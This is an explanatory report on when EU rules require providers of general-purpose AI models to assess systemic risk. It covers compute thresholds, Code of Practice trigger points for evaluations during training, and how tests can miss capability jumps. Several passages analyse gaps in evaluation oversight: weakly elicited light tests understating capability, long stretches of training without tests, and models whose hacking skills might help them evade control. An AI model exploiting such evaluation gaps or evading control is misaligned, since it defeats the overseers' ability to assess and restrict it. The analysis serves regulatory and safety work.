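# When EU rules require systemic risk assessment of general-purpose AI models

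## What do the EU rules require, and from what moment?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and are stricter for riskier uses. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the large models that many such products run on. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples.

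The heaviest duties in that chapter apply to providers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society, for as long as the model exists. A provider is a company or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based.

A model gains abilities during training and can gain more after release if its developer trains it further, connects it to new tools or gives it more computing power for each answer. An assessment therefore covers only the model as it was when tested. The Act specifies little about when a provider must reassess its model. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules through its AI Office, has published its interpretation of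 when the duty begins.

### Which models carry systemic risk

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute. There are exceptions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it.

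Article 51 of the Act classifies some of these models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Because high-impact capabilities can't be observed directly, Article 51 includes a presumption that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model.

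A provider can contest the presumption, but the Commission has set narrow limits on how. The provider carries the burden of proof and has to show, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model will not be among the most advanced. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, since in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks that the safeguards address. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and end only when it tells the provider that it accepts them.

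The definition refers to "the most advanced models", a standard that the Commission's guidelines acknowledge changes over time, but the 10^25 threshold has not changed since legislators set it. The Commission can adjust the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* still gave the figure as 10^25 in November.

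An ageing compute threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier, which takes effort from their providers and attention from the AI Office. But it has an advantage in timing, because a company budgets its compute before training and so can know in advance that a model will cross the threshold. A rule that applied only once a model's capabilities were known would start too late to cover training, since the company has to train and test the model to learn what it can do.

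### What the Act demands and what the Code adds

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber-attack. It sets no timetable for evaluations. The closest the Act comes to one is in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, where the legislators expect providers to "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" throughout the model's lifecycle.

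Taken literally, continuous assessment is impossible, because thorough testing takes time and a model in training keeps changing. The Commission's guidelines offer a workable version that combines ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, which in practice binds it to them.

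The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) turns this general idea into steps and deadlines. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers with systemic-risk models, and it is the one that matters for timing. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments in this chapter, from identifying risks to reporting incidents. The risks to be identified always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU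 expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but the drafters wrote into the chapter that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. European Parliament Research contrasts the Code with harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Meeting such a standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance, which following the Code does not. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. So for now the most detailed statement of when assessments fall due is the Code, which providers commit to voluntarily.

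According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, and signatories may withdraw at any time.

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories as of September 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are the signatories most likely to have models with systemic risk. Many of the others are smaller European firms for which the safety chapter is optional, because they neither have such a model nor intend to build one. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of what share of frontier models the chapter covers.

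The list of signatories to the Commission's AI code has also shrunk. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported about 26 at the start, and an earlier copy of the European Commission page listed 28. None of the large developers has since dropped off the list.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the opposite course to a firm that skips the safety chapter. It signed that chapter alone, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported, and has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

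Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed the Code. It declined in July 2025, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on ...". *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) named Meta's Llama, alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, as the kind of model the safety chapter is meant for. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed either.

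A company that has a systemic-risk model but has not signed the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and report to the AI Office how it does so. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests throughout a model's lifecycle, both for information and for access to the model so that the AI Office can run its own evaluations. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code.

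Companies that have not signed the Code are not bound by its four-week and two-week deadlines, its tests at set points during training or its six-monthly updates. The Act still requires Meta, which has not signed, to assess systemic risk continuously, and the AI Office can use the Code as a yardstick, but Meta has not promised to meet any particular date. In a gap analysis, such a company would at least have to explain what it does in place of each deadline.

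### When the clock starts

The duty to assess systemic risk applies throughout a model's lifecycle. In its guidelines, the European Commission defines the lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, the training on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before it do not count. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by others on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

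The Commission chose this broad notion because developers do not produce models one at a time in neat succession. They compress them, merge them and train smaller ones on the outputs of larger ones, and it is often unclear where one model stops and the next starts. Under the Commission's approach a provider cannot escape its duties by declaring each new stage a new model. A version with months of extra training on reasoning problems is still the same model, and so the provider has to keep the earlier assessment current. (The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before release, which complicates matters for models that stay inside the company.)

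Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. Since companies plan their compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's lifecycle, because later training can push it over the threshold. The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can then designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative.

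Notification may therefore come before the duties formally apply. Under the guidelines, a provider must comply from the moment its model meets one of the conditions in Article 51, and a model on its first day of training has used almost no compute. But that day is already part of the lifecycle throughout which the provider must assess risks, so the two passages do not quite agree. The safer reading for a company that foresees its model crossing the threshold is that it should assess risks from the start of the training run. A company that preferred to wait until the model passed 10^25 could cite the Commission's sentence on classification.

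The share of training this affects depends on the size of the run. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations that proceeds at an even pace for 100 days passes the threshold on day 20, after a fifth of the work. Larger runs pass it after a smaller share of the work, so for the biggest models the disputed stretch is a small part of training, when the model is least capable.

Judging by the public record, the guidelines have not changed since July 2025. In May 2026, the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered the text of 18 July 2025 and mentioned no successor. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the guidelines two different dates in 2026, but these look like mistakes because the content it summarises, including the 10^23 criterion, is that of the 2025 text. The Commission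 has promised to review the guidelines as technology and markets develop, but has not given a date.

### The dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone under them for the first year. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe that year as a period of informal collaboration between providers and the AI Office's technical staff. The Commission also told signatories that it would not necessarily treat a commitment as broken if they had not carried it out in full immediately after signing.

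Enforcement, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and some concerned model safety, external evaluation and monitoring after release.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a model is defined broadly enough to include all later development by its provider, a company could argue that an upgraded version of a model from early 2025 still has the longer deadline, however much it has improved. That would be an aggressive argument, and it will stop mattering in August 2027. Until then, it is a reason to ask which pre-training run any updated model comes from.

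The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Mayer Brown lists no change to the duties of model providers.

### Light tests that recur and a full assessment tied to events

Under the Code, signatories' assessment consists of two activities that differ in depth and in what triggers them. The more frequent is the lighter-touch evaluation, which Samwald and colleagues describe as a test, for instance an automated one, that need not meet the standards in Appendix 3 of the chapter. Those standards cover the quality of serious evaluations, including how hard testers must work to bring out a model's full capability (elicitation), what resources the testing team needs, and when outside evaluators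 must take part. Signatories run lighter-touch evaluations throughout a model's lifecycle, at trigger points they choose. A trigger point may be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a widening of user access, or a change in the tools or inference compute available to the model.

The full assessment has four steps. First, the signatory identifies the systemic risks that could stem from the model. Second, it analyses each risk by running state-of-the-art evaluations, modelling how the harm would come about, and estimating its probability and severity. Third, it decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it set beforehand and a safety margin for factors such as weak elicitation and later gains in capability. Fourth, if the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step. It may reuse earlier work that still fits the model.

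At a minimum, a signatory must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the market. It must complete another when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold and, with some exceptions, every six months for its most capable models on the market. None of these triggers is tied to intervals in training or falls in the middle of pre-training.

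Signatories promise to widen or deepen their assessment, or to run the whole process, "based on the results" of the light tests, of monitoring after release and of information about serious incidents. The Code sets no score at which this must happen, so the provider decides. The light tests may skip the standards of Appendix 3, which matters because a quick automated test with little elicitation tends to understate what a model can do. If it understates enough, the result that should have prompted a closer look never appears. The argument for allowing light tests is that a full assessment can take weeks of skilled work. If the Code required one at every checkpoint, companies would either stop training to wait for it or reduce it to a light test. Frequent rough measurements with a careful one before release are a sensible compromise, provided that the rough ones tend to overstate risk rather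 than understate it.

Measure 4.2 covers more of training than the list of events suggests. Signatories promise to develop or release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, so they must make some judgement about acceptability during training. The chapter does not make clear how thorough that judgement must be before the first full assessment, and a signatory could reasonably base it on light tests and the results for an earlier, similar model.

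### The Framework and its deadlines

A signatory must describe and justify its trigger points and its criteria for accepting risk in its Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), its standing document on how it handles systemic risk. The Framework covers all of the signatory's models, while a separate Model Report covers each model's own risks. The criteria include tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and the safeguards each tier would require. For risks with such tiers, the signatory must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. This estimate is one of the few parts of the Code that look beyond the next test.

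The document must also name who is responsible for what. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a study issued by the Commission's publications office on 28 October 2026, distinguishes four roles: oversight of risk management, ownership of the risks, support and monitoring, and independent assurance that the system works. This means an identifiable person should be responsible for deciding whether to test at a given moment.

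A signatory must confirm the Framework both within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Confirming it means obtaining the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the Framework, and of every update, within five business days of confirmation, but does not approve it.

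A company training its first systemic-risk model can be well into the run before it must confirm its Framework. Suppose that in the 100-day run above, the provider finishes its compute estimate the day before training starts and takes the maximum time allowed at each step. It notifies on day 14 and confirms the Framework on day 42. By then the run has used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the threshold, and for those six weeks the company need not have a confirmed document that says when it will test. The Act requires notification "without delay", so using the full two weeks would be hard to defend. Established developers already have Frameworks from earlier models, so the gap mostly concerns newcomers.

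After that, signatories review the Framework every 12 months from the model's release, or sooner if they have reason to think that it has become inadequate or that they are not following it. A material change in how a company develops its models is one such reason, and a serious incident with a similar model, including another company's, can be another. The review must cover what the company expects to do over the next 12 months and any failures to follow the Framework since the last review. If the company finds a risk of further failures, it must draw up a plan to remedy them.

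## Who decides when a model is tested during training?

The provider decides, and the AI Office can question the decision afterwards. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code's safety chapter (second paragraph, point (1)(a)), signatories have to run their lighter-touch evaluations only "at appropriate trigger points", which they justify in the Framework. The chapter sets no minimum number of these evaluations and no maximum interval between them.

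Samwald and colleagues list six kinds of trigger point only as examples. They introduce the list with "e.g." and join its items with "and/or", so a company may use one, several, or something else.

### What each kind of trigger means in practice

A trigger based on time is the simplest. A company could run the same automated tests every second Monday, whatever state the model is in, and anyone with access to the logs could check that it had. Tests on fixed dates also catch changes that nobody expected to matter, and they can continue after release. But a fixed interval doesn't follow what happens in training. The model may change little in one fortnight and go through a whole round of fine-tuning in the next.

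Companies tend to set triggers based on training compute as multiples, such as a test at each doubling, because the same amount of extra compute matters more early in a run than late in it. They often state the multiple in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better training methods. If a new method needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles for a given number of operations. Companies can schedule these tests before training begins.

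The end of a development stage, such as pre-training or a round of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), is a natural time to test a model. The model is not changing then, and its developer will usually want to test it anyway. But the developer decides what counts as a stage. If it treats six months of reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) as a single stage, a rule of one test per stage requires only one test in that time.

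The other three examples concern how people use the model. A user-access trigger would apply before a company opens the model to another group, for instance when it extends access from the research team to all staff. An inference-compute trigger would apply when the company lets the model work longer on each answer. This can allow the model to solve harder problems without further training, so a rule based only on training compute would not cover the change.

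A model's affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, and they include tools such as a web browser or access to a network. METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates frontier models, used the term more broadly in its template *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) to cover weak oversight, poor security, the number of users and interaction with other AI systems. Under that definition, a company could need to retest an otherwise unchanged model because it had relaxed its supervision of the model. Such changes matter most after release, but they can also happen during development, when engineers start working with an unfinished model or connect it to the internet.

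### How the drafts lost their numbers

An earlier version of the Code was more definite. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divided the lifecycle into five phases, from before training to after retirement, and set out what signatories should do in each. Before the final training run, a signatory would need a Framework ready to implement, tests already designed and tried out, and evaluators who knew when they would be needed. During training, it would assess the model at milestones fixed in advance, set where the model could become significantly more capable. The draft's example was a milestone at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, with wider spacing early in training and closer spacing later.

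Under the same draft, if results suggested that the model was approaching a high tier of risk and might cross into it before the next milestone, the signatory would have to collect more evidence before training to that milestone. The drafters said they wanted to specify milestones "beyond the generic 'continuous'".

The third draft followed in March 2025, about three months after the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Its general commitment was looser. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would assess risk "at appropriate points along the entire model lifecycle". The detailed measures kept some of the earlier precision, as the passages quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* show. Signatories would define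 and document their milestones before training started, at points where the risks could materially increase. The examples came in three groups:

- compute, again with the two- to fourfold figure;
- the development process, such as a phase of fine-tuning, or the moment before more people or more tools come into play;
- metrics, such as a set level of training loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) or a set score on an evaluation.

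Signatories would also have needed a procedure, such as automated benchmarks run in real time, to spot changes in risk serious enough to warrant pausing development.

The final text drops the two- to fourfold figure, the metrics, and the requirement to document milestones before training starts. Because that last requirement is gone, a newcomer can start its first large run without a confirmed Framework. The final text also drops the rule about collecting more evidence before the next milestone and the procedure for spotting changes that warrant a pause, although Measure 4.2 still bars signatories from continuing development if they have not found the risks acceptable. It adds time and inference compute to the examples, and again relies mainly on the word "continuously", which the drafters had called generic six months earlier.

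The two- to fourfold figure was only an example in both drafts, so dropping it did not remove a binding requirement. But it gave regulators and companies a common point of reference, and a signatory that tested at every tenfold increase would have had to explain why it had gone so far beyond the example. Under the final text, the signatory must still justify its choice, though the chapter offers nothing to compare it with.

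The drafters wanted measures to be specific, which was a reason to keep the compute number, but they also wanted to avoid unnecessary "proxy terms or metrics" and to keep the Code valid as the technology changed. Dropping the number fits the second aim because compute is a proxy for capability, and how good a proxy it is depends on training methods. Industry pressure may also have contributed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called some of the draft's provisions "overly complex, inflexible" and warned that they would use up limited resources for risk management without clear benefit. It is hard to tell how much this influenced the drafters.

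Inference Magazine criticized the third draft from the other side. It counted the word "appropriate" 107 times in the safety section and argued that AI Office staff would get to decide what such language meant and could, for example, repeatedly halt training for very long tests. The final text makes this less likely, because the company makes the first choice and may use quick automated tests. But a company may still learn what the AI Office considers appropriate only when the AI Office asks why it did not test more often.

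### The rules companies have published

Before the Code existed, frontier developers already had their own rules for when to test models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a feature that company safety policies share, with tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, listed published policies from five of the eight developers it compared (*Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025): Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, version 2), Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0), Meta and xAI. It listed none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

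The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarised a numerical rule in Anthropic's policy. The company first ran preliminary tests. A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning, then triggered a comprehensive evaluation. This included threat modelling, practical tests, elicitation under conditions an attacker might create, and forecasts. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer reviewed the results and decided whether stronger safeguards were necessary.

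That rule was stricter than the Code in one respect, because a weak preliminary test could not prevent full testing. The rule required full testing based on compute and elapsed time, which a company can measure without making a judgment, whereas under the Code it depends on what the light tests find. But Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, so the rule is evidence of what a company was once willing to promise, not of Anthropic's current practice.

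A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, but signatories to the Code must attach a changelog to every update of the Framework, with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The AI Office receives every update, so if a company doubled the interval between its tests, the Office could see the change and read the reason. Outsiders might not see it, because a company's public policy need not match its Framework word for word, and under the METR template companies publish summaries of the Framework only "as necessary".

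METR's template is the most concrete attempt to fill in the Code's blanks. In its version of November 2025, METR has a hypothetical developer run light tests:

- at each doubling of effective compute;
- after each phase of post-training, which is the training that follows pre-training;
- before new teams get access to the model;
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities;
- before the company uses the model to run significant internal operations;
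- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

The last item restores the metrics that the drafters dropped. At each point, the developer works out which risk tier the model has reached and adjusts its safeguards to match. The list leaves out inference compute and fixed dates, which are two of the examples in the final Code. METR's August version introduced the same triggers with "such as". The November version uses "including", which turns the examples into a list that the developer would have to follow.

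Where the Code asks for a justification, the template has only a bracketed placeholder for the developer to fill in. METR warns that it does not consider the template state of the art, that the template may not fully comply with the Code, and that it does not represent METR's recommendations. Still, the missing justification is the hardest part of the task. A company can copy a list of triggers in minutes, but to justify it, the company would need to show that a model is unlikely to go from comfortably below a risk tier to above it between tests, and that the results would arrive in time to act on them.

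### How much training fits between two tests

Testing a model at every fourfold increase in compute can leave 75% of a training run's compute between the last two tests. This happens when a company tests the finished model and schedules its earlier tests by counting back from there. If compute grows by a factor of k between tests, the last gap contains 1 − 1/k of all the compute in the run. The table applies this formula to a 90-day run at a constant rate of compute, with days rounded, for the range of factors that companies have used.

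| Growth in compute between tests | Share of the run's compute in the last gap | Length of the last gap | Days on which earlier tests fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 45 days | 45, 23, 11, 6 and earlier |
| 4 times | 75% | about 68 days | 23, 6, 1 and earlier |
| 6 times | about 83% | 75 days | 15, 3 and earlier |

Under the fourfold rule, the company tests on days 1, 6 and 23 and then not again until the run ends more than two months later. Most of the tests fall in the period when the model is weakest. Testing at each doubling is better, but half of the compute is still used without a test along the way. These gaps result from scheduling tests at multiples of compute. Whether they are dangerous depends on whether capabilities can jump between tests.

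Companies may prefer to count forward, for example from the 10^25 threshold, and add a test at the end. The last multiple will then rarely coincide with the end of the run, and the longest gap between tests depends on where it falls. For a factor of four, that gap covers between 43% and 75% of the run's compute. It is 43% if the last multiple falls four sevenths of the way through, because the previous test was at one seventh and the final test is another three sevenths away. On a 90-day run, the longest stretch without a test is therefore at least about 39 days.

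The second draft's advice to test more closely towards the end addresses this weakness, and testing at fixed intervals can too. A company that tests every 14 days during a 90-day run would do six tests, plus one at the end. From day 14 onwards, compute never more than doubles between tests, and no interval accounts for more than 16% of the total. Six automated tests are a modest burden for a company that can afford a run of this size. A rule requiring a test at each doubling or every two weeks, whichever came first, would be easy to state, and easier to justify than a rule based only on multiples of compute.

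More thorough tests take too long for such a schedule. The third draft mentioned 20 business days, or four weeks, as a sign that evaluators had enough time for an assessment before release. An evaluation of that length starting on day 23 of the 90-day run would finish around day 51. Under the doubling rule, the next test would have been due almost a week earlier, and the model in training would have received more than twice as much compute as the copy the evaluators were studying. The company would have to pause the run or accept results that describe an older version of the model. Light tests avoid this problem because developers can run them within hours or days on a saved copy while training continues.

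Compute multiples also leave a gap after pre-training. If a company tests a model when pre-training ends and next plans to test it at a fourfold increase, it could spend up to three times the compute of pre-training on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before the rule required another test. A small fraction of that compute can improve a model considerably. Anthropic's old rule covered this gap with a six-month limit on fine-tuning, and METR's template covers it with a test after each phase of post-training. A signatory that relied on compute alone would have difficulty explaining why it had no similar safeguard.

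### When a result calls for a closer look

Under point (1)(d) of the same paragraph in Measure 1.2, a light test can lead signatories to deepen or widen their assessment, or to run it in full. They must also take the result into account in their safeguards, so a company might restrict access to a model immediately and investigate afterwards. Signatories can also have grounds to reassess the Framework, including the trigger points, if the test shows that the model's capabilities have changed materially or are likely to.

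One of the example tiers for cyber offence in METR's template begins where a model can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. If an automated test during a training run showed a model solving half of the two-hour challenges, the company could add longer challenges and give the model better tools (more depth), or check whether the same skills would help it evade control (more breadth). It could also decide that two hours is far enough below eight and carry on. Point (1)(d) does not rule out this last response, as long as the company can defend it.

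Continuing to train could leave a developer without required safeguards, because some must be in place before the model reaches the tier. In METR's example, a developer must protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against most malicious attackers before it develops a model that can meet the eight-hour standard. If a test finds that the model has already crossed the tier, it is too late to meet that requirement. The second draft covered this case with its rule on models that might cross a tier before the next milestone. In the final Code, the nearest equivalents are the safety margin and the Framework's forecast of when the company will reach a higher tier, and neither is tied to the next test.

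Light tests also become less useful as models improve. Inference Magazine calls the reasoning behind such tests of older models a kind of "proof by non-example". If GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, does badly on multiple-choice questions about biology, it is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, so it needs no further testing. A good score proves much less. The magazine gives the example of a student who, with help from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, built a nuclear fusor, a small device that fuses atomic nuclei, in his kitchen in 36 hours. A quiz would have shown only what people already expected, that the model knew a lot about fusors, and would not have prevented the project.

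A more realistic test would have perhaps 100 copies of a model write a plan and order the parts online. That would take much more compute, and the company would have to decide whether to pause if six copies succeed or only if 60 do. Tests that take little compute are useful for clearing weak models but poor at measuring how dangerous strong ones are, so a high score should lead to a more thorough evaluation whether or not anyone finds it alarming. This conclusion is narrower than the magazine's, which was that nobody yet had the tools to regulate AI development well, but it seems better supported.

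The Code's recitals give this reading some support. Samwald and colleagues write there that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule the risk out. Once a model does well on a quick test, that test can no longer rule the risk out, so the exception no longer applies. On this view, a company whose automated benchmarks can no longer rule out risk would have to test its models more thoroughly at most of its trigger points. The Code does not say this explicitly, and few companies would do it voluntarily in the middle of a training run.

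### What would count as appropriate

The AI Office has not yet explained in public what makes a trigger point appropriate. The nearest model is the European Commission study of October 2026 on Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk inside a company. The study examines the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding provisions and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (courts prefer the reading that gives a rule practical effect). It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a checklist for companies. No comparable study seems to exist for Commitment 1, which contains the trigger points.

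The AI Office also discusses the Code with signatories in a taskforce, which could naturally discuss trigger points. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the safety discussion at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered how data on the use of released models can help assess risk, and "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern how much risk a model adds to what already exists.

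The Commitment 8 study's method can be tried on trigger points without waiting for an official version. The ordinary meaning of the words settles little because the examples are open-ended. The surrounding text helps more. The Framework must be state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so a company that tests much less often than its competitors starts at a disadvantage. The chapter's recitals also call for an interpretation "focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation", and proportionality would allow less frequent testing of a model well behind the frontier.

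Some choices about when to test look indefensible. A company that tested only at the end of training would have no results during the run, although the duty to assess applies throughout it. A rule based only on compute would also be hard to defend if the company did most of its work in post-training. The choice between a twofold and a fourfold interval is much harder to settle from the text, and a company that chose fourfold could point out that the drafters once used that figure.

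## Can a capability jump slip between two tests during training?

A capability jump can slip between two tests, at least for individual skills, and mostly after pre-training. Whether a company tests at every doubling of compute or at every fourfold increase matters only if a model can gain a lot in between. Wide spacing adds little risk if dangerous skills grow steadily, because the company can see each one approaching its risk tier. But if skills appear suddenly, a model can be well below a tier at one test and above it at the next.

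### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and large ones have. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict these abilities. In a typical case, such as multi-step reasoning, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until training compute or the number of parameters (a model's weights) reached a certain level, then rose steeply.

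Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a score such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, jumps sharply, while the probability the model gives to each correct token (a word or part of a word) rises smoothly over the same range of models.

A model's underlying skill can improve steadily while its score on a test that counts only finished tasks stays near zero and then rises sharply. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps in a row and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. As that chance rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95%, the chance of finishing the task rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60%.

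The jump is still real for risk assessment. An attack on a network has to work from start to finish, so the all-or-nothing score is the one closest to the harm. The lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is that a company can see the jump coming if it also scores partial progress. The Code leaves the choice of score to the company.

The dispute continues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes abrupt gains on particular tasks and extends the idea to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through long problems. The survey's papers came from a search for the phrase "emergent abilities", which probably favours researchers who accept the idea.

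In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by contrast, Google DeepMind bases its safety plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort. The company accepts that sudden gains happen, but considers them manageable if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. It cites evidence that surprises on narrow tasks are fairly rare, and that performance almost never goes from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling. It also argues that a jump in one skill seldom makes a model dangerous, because a harmful project needs many skills and the model's other skills still limit what it can do.

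That is a reasonable case for planning one generation of models ahead, but it is less reassuring about tests within a single run. A rise in a model's success rate from 10% to 60% between two tests would fit Google DeepMind's claim, yet it could still move the model into a new tier, such as the one in METR's template that begins when a model solves half of the eight-hour hacking challenges. The company also has a stake in the assumption, since it acknowledges that adequate protection would be economically infeasible if gains were completely unpredictable.

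The assumption of smooth progress is about inputs such as research effort, not calendar time. If AI systems take over more of the research, progress could look smooth per unit of effort but still jump from one month to the next. A company that tests every two weeks would then see larger gains between tests. A rule based on raw training compute would not adjust either, because better methods can raise capability without more compute. A rule based on effective compute would account for some of that improvement.

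### What compute predicts before and after reinforcement learning

Training compute predicts a model's potential capability better than its capability at the time of a test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated, for each amount of compute, a level near the highest that models reached after post-training. This level rose consistently with compute, but the scores of models straight out of pre-training often did not, and some models with more compute scored lower than models with less. A poor score at the end of pre-training is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay below a capability tier.

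A developer could roughly forecast a finished model's performance from the model's prediction error on unseen text after pre-training, which it records anyway, if it knew how much reinforcement learning would follow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that this error strongly predicted a model's score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that the relationship became more consistent as that amount increased. The error was a weaker predictor of the score just before reinforcement learning began.

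Gains during reinforcement learning follow a different curve from gains in pre-training. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), modelled the share of problems a model solves as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. In the version that later researchers use, the formula is:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the model's starting score, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Progress is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the ceiling.

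With B equal to 2, the model has made 20% of its total gain from reinforcement learning at half of Cmid and 80% at twice Cmid, so 60% of the gain falls within one fourfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. With B equal to 1, a third does. A fourfold increase near either end of the curve contains far less of the gain, so a company can't tell which kind of interval it is in from a rule that treats all multiples of compute alike. If pre-training took most of the model's total compute, that total may hardly change during the fourfold increase.

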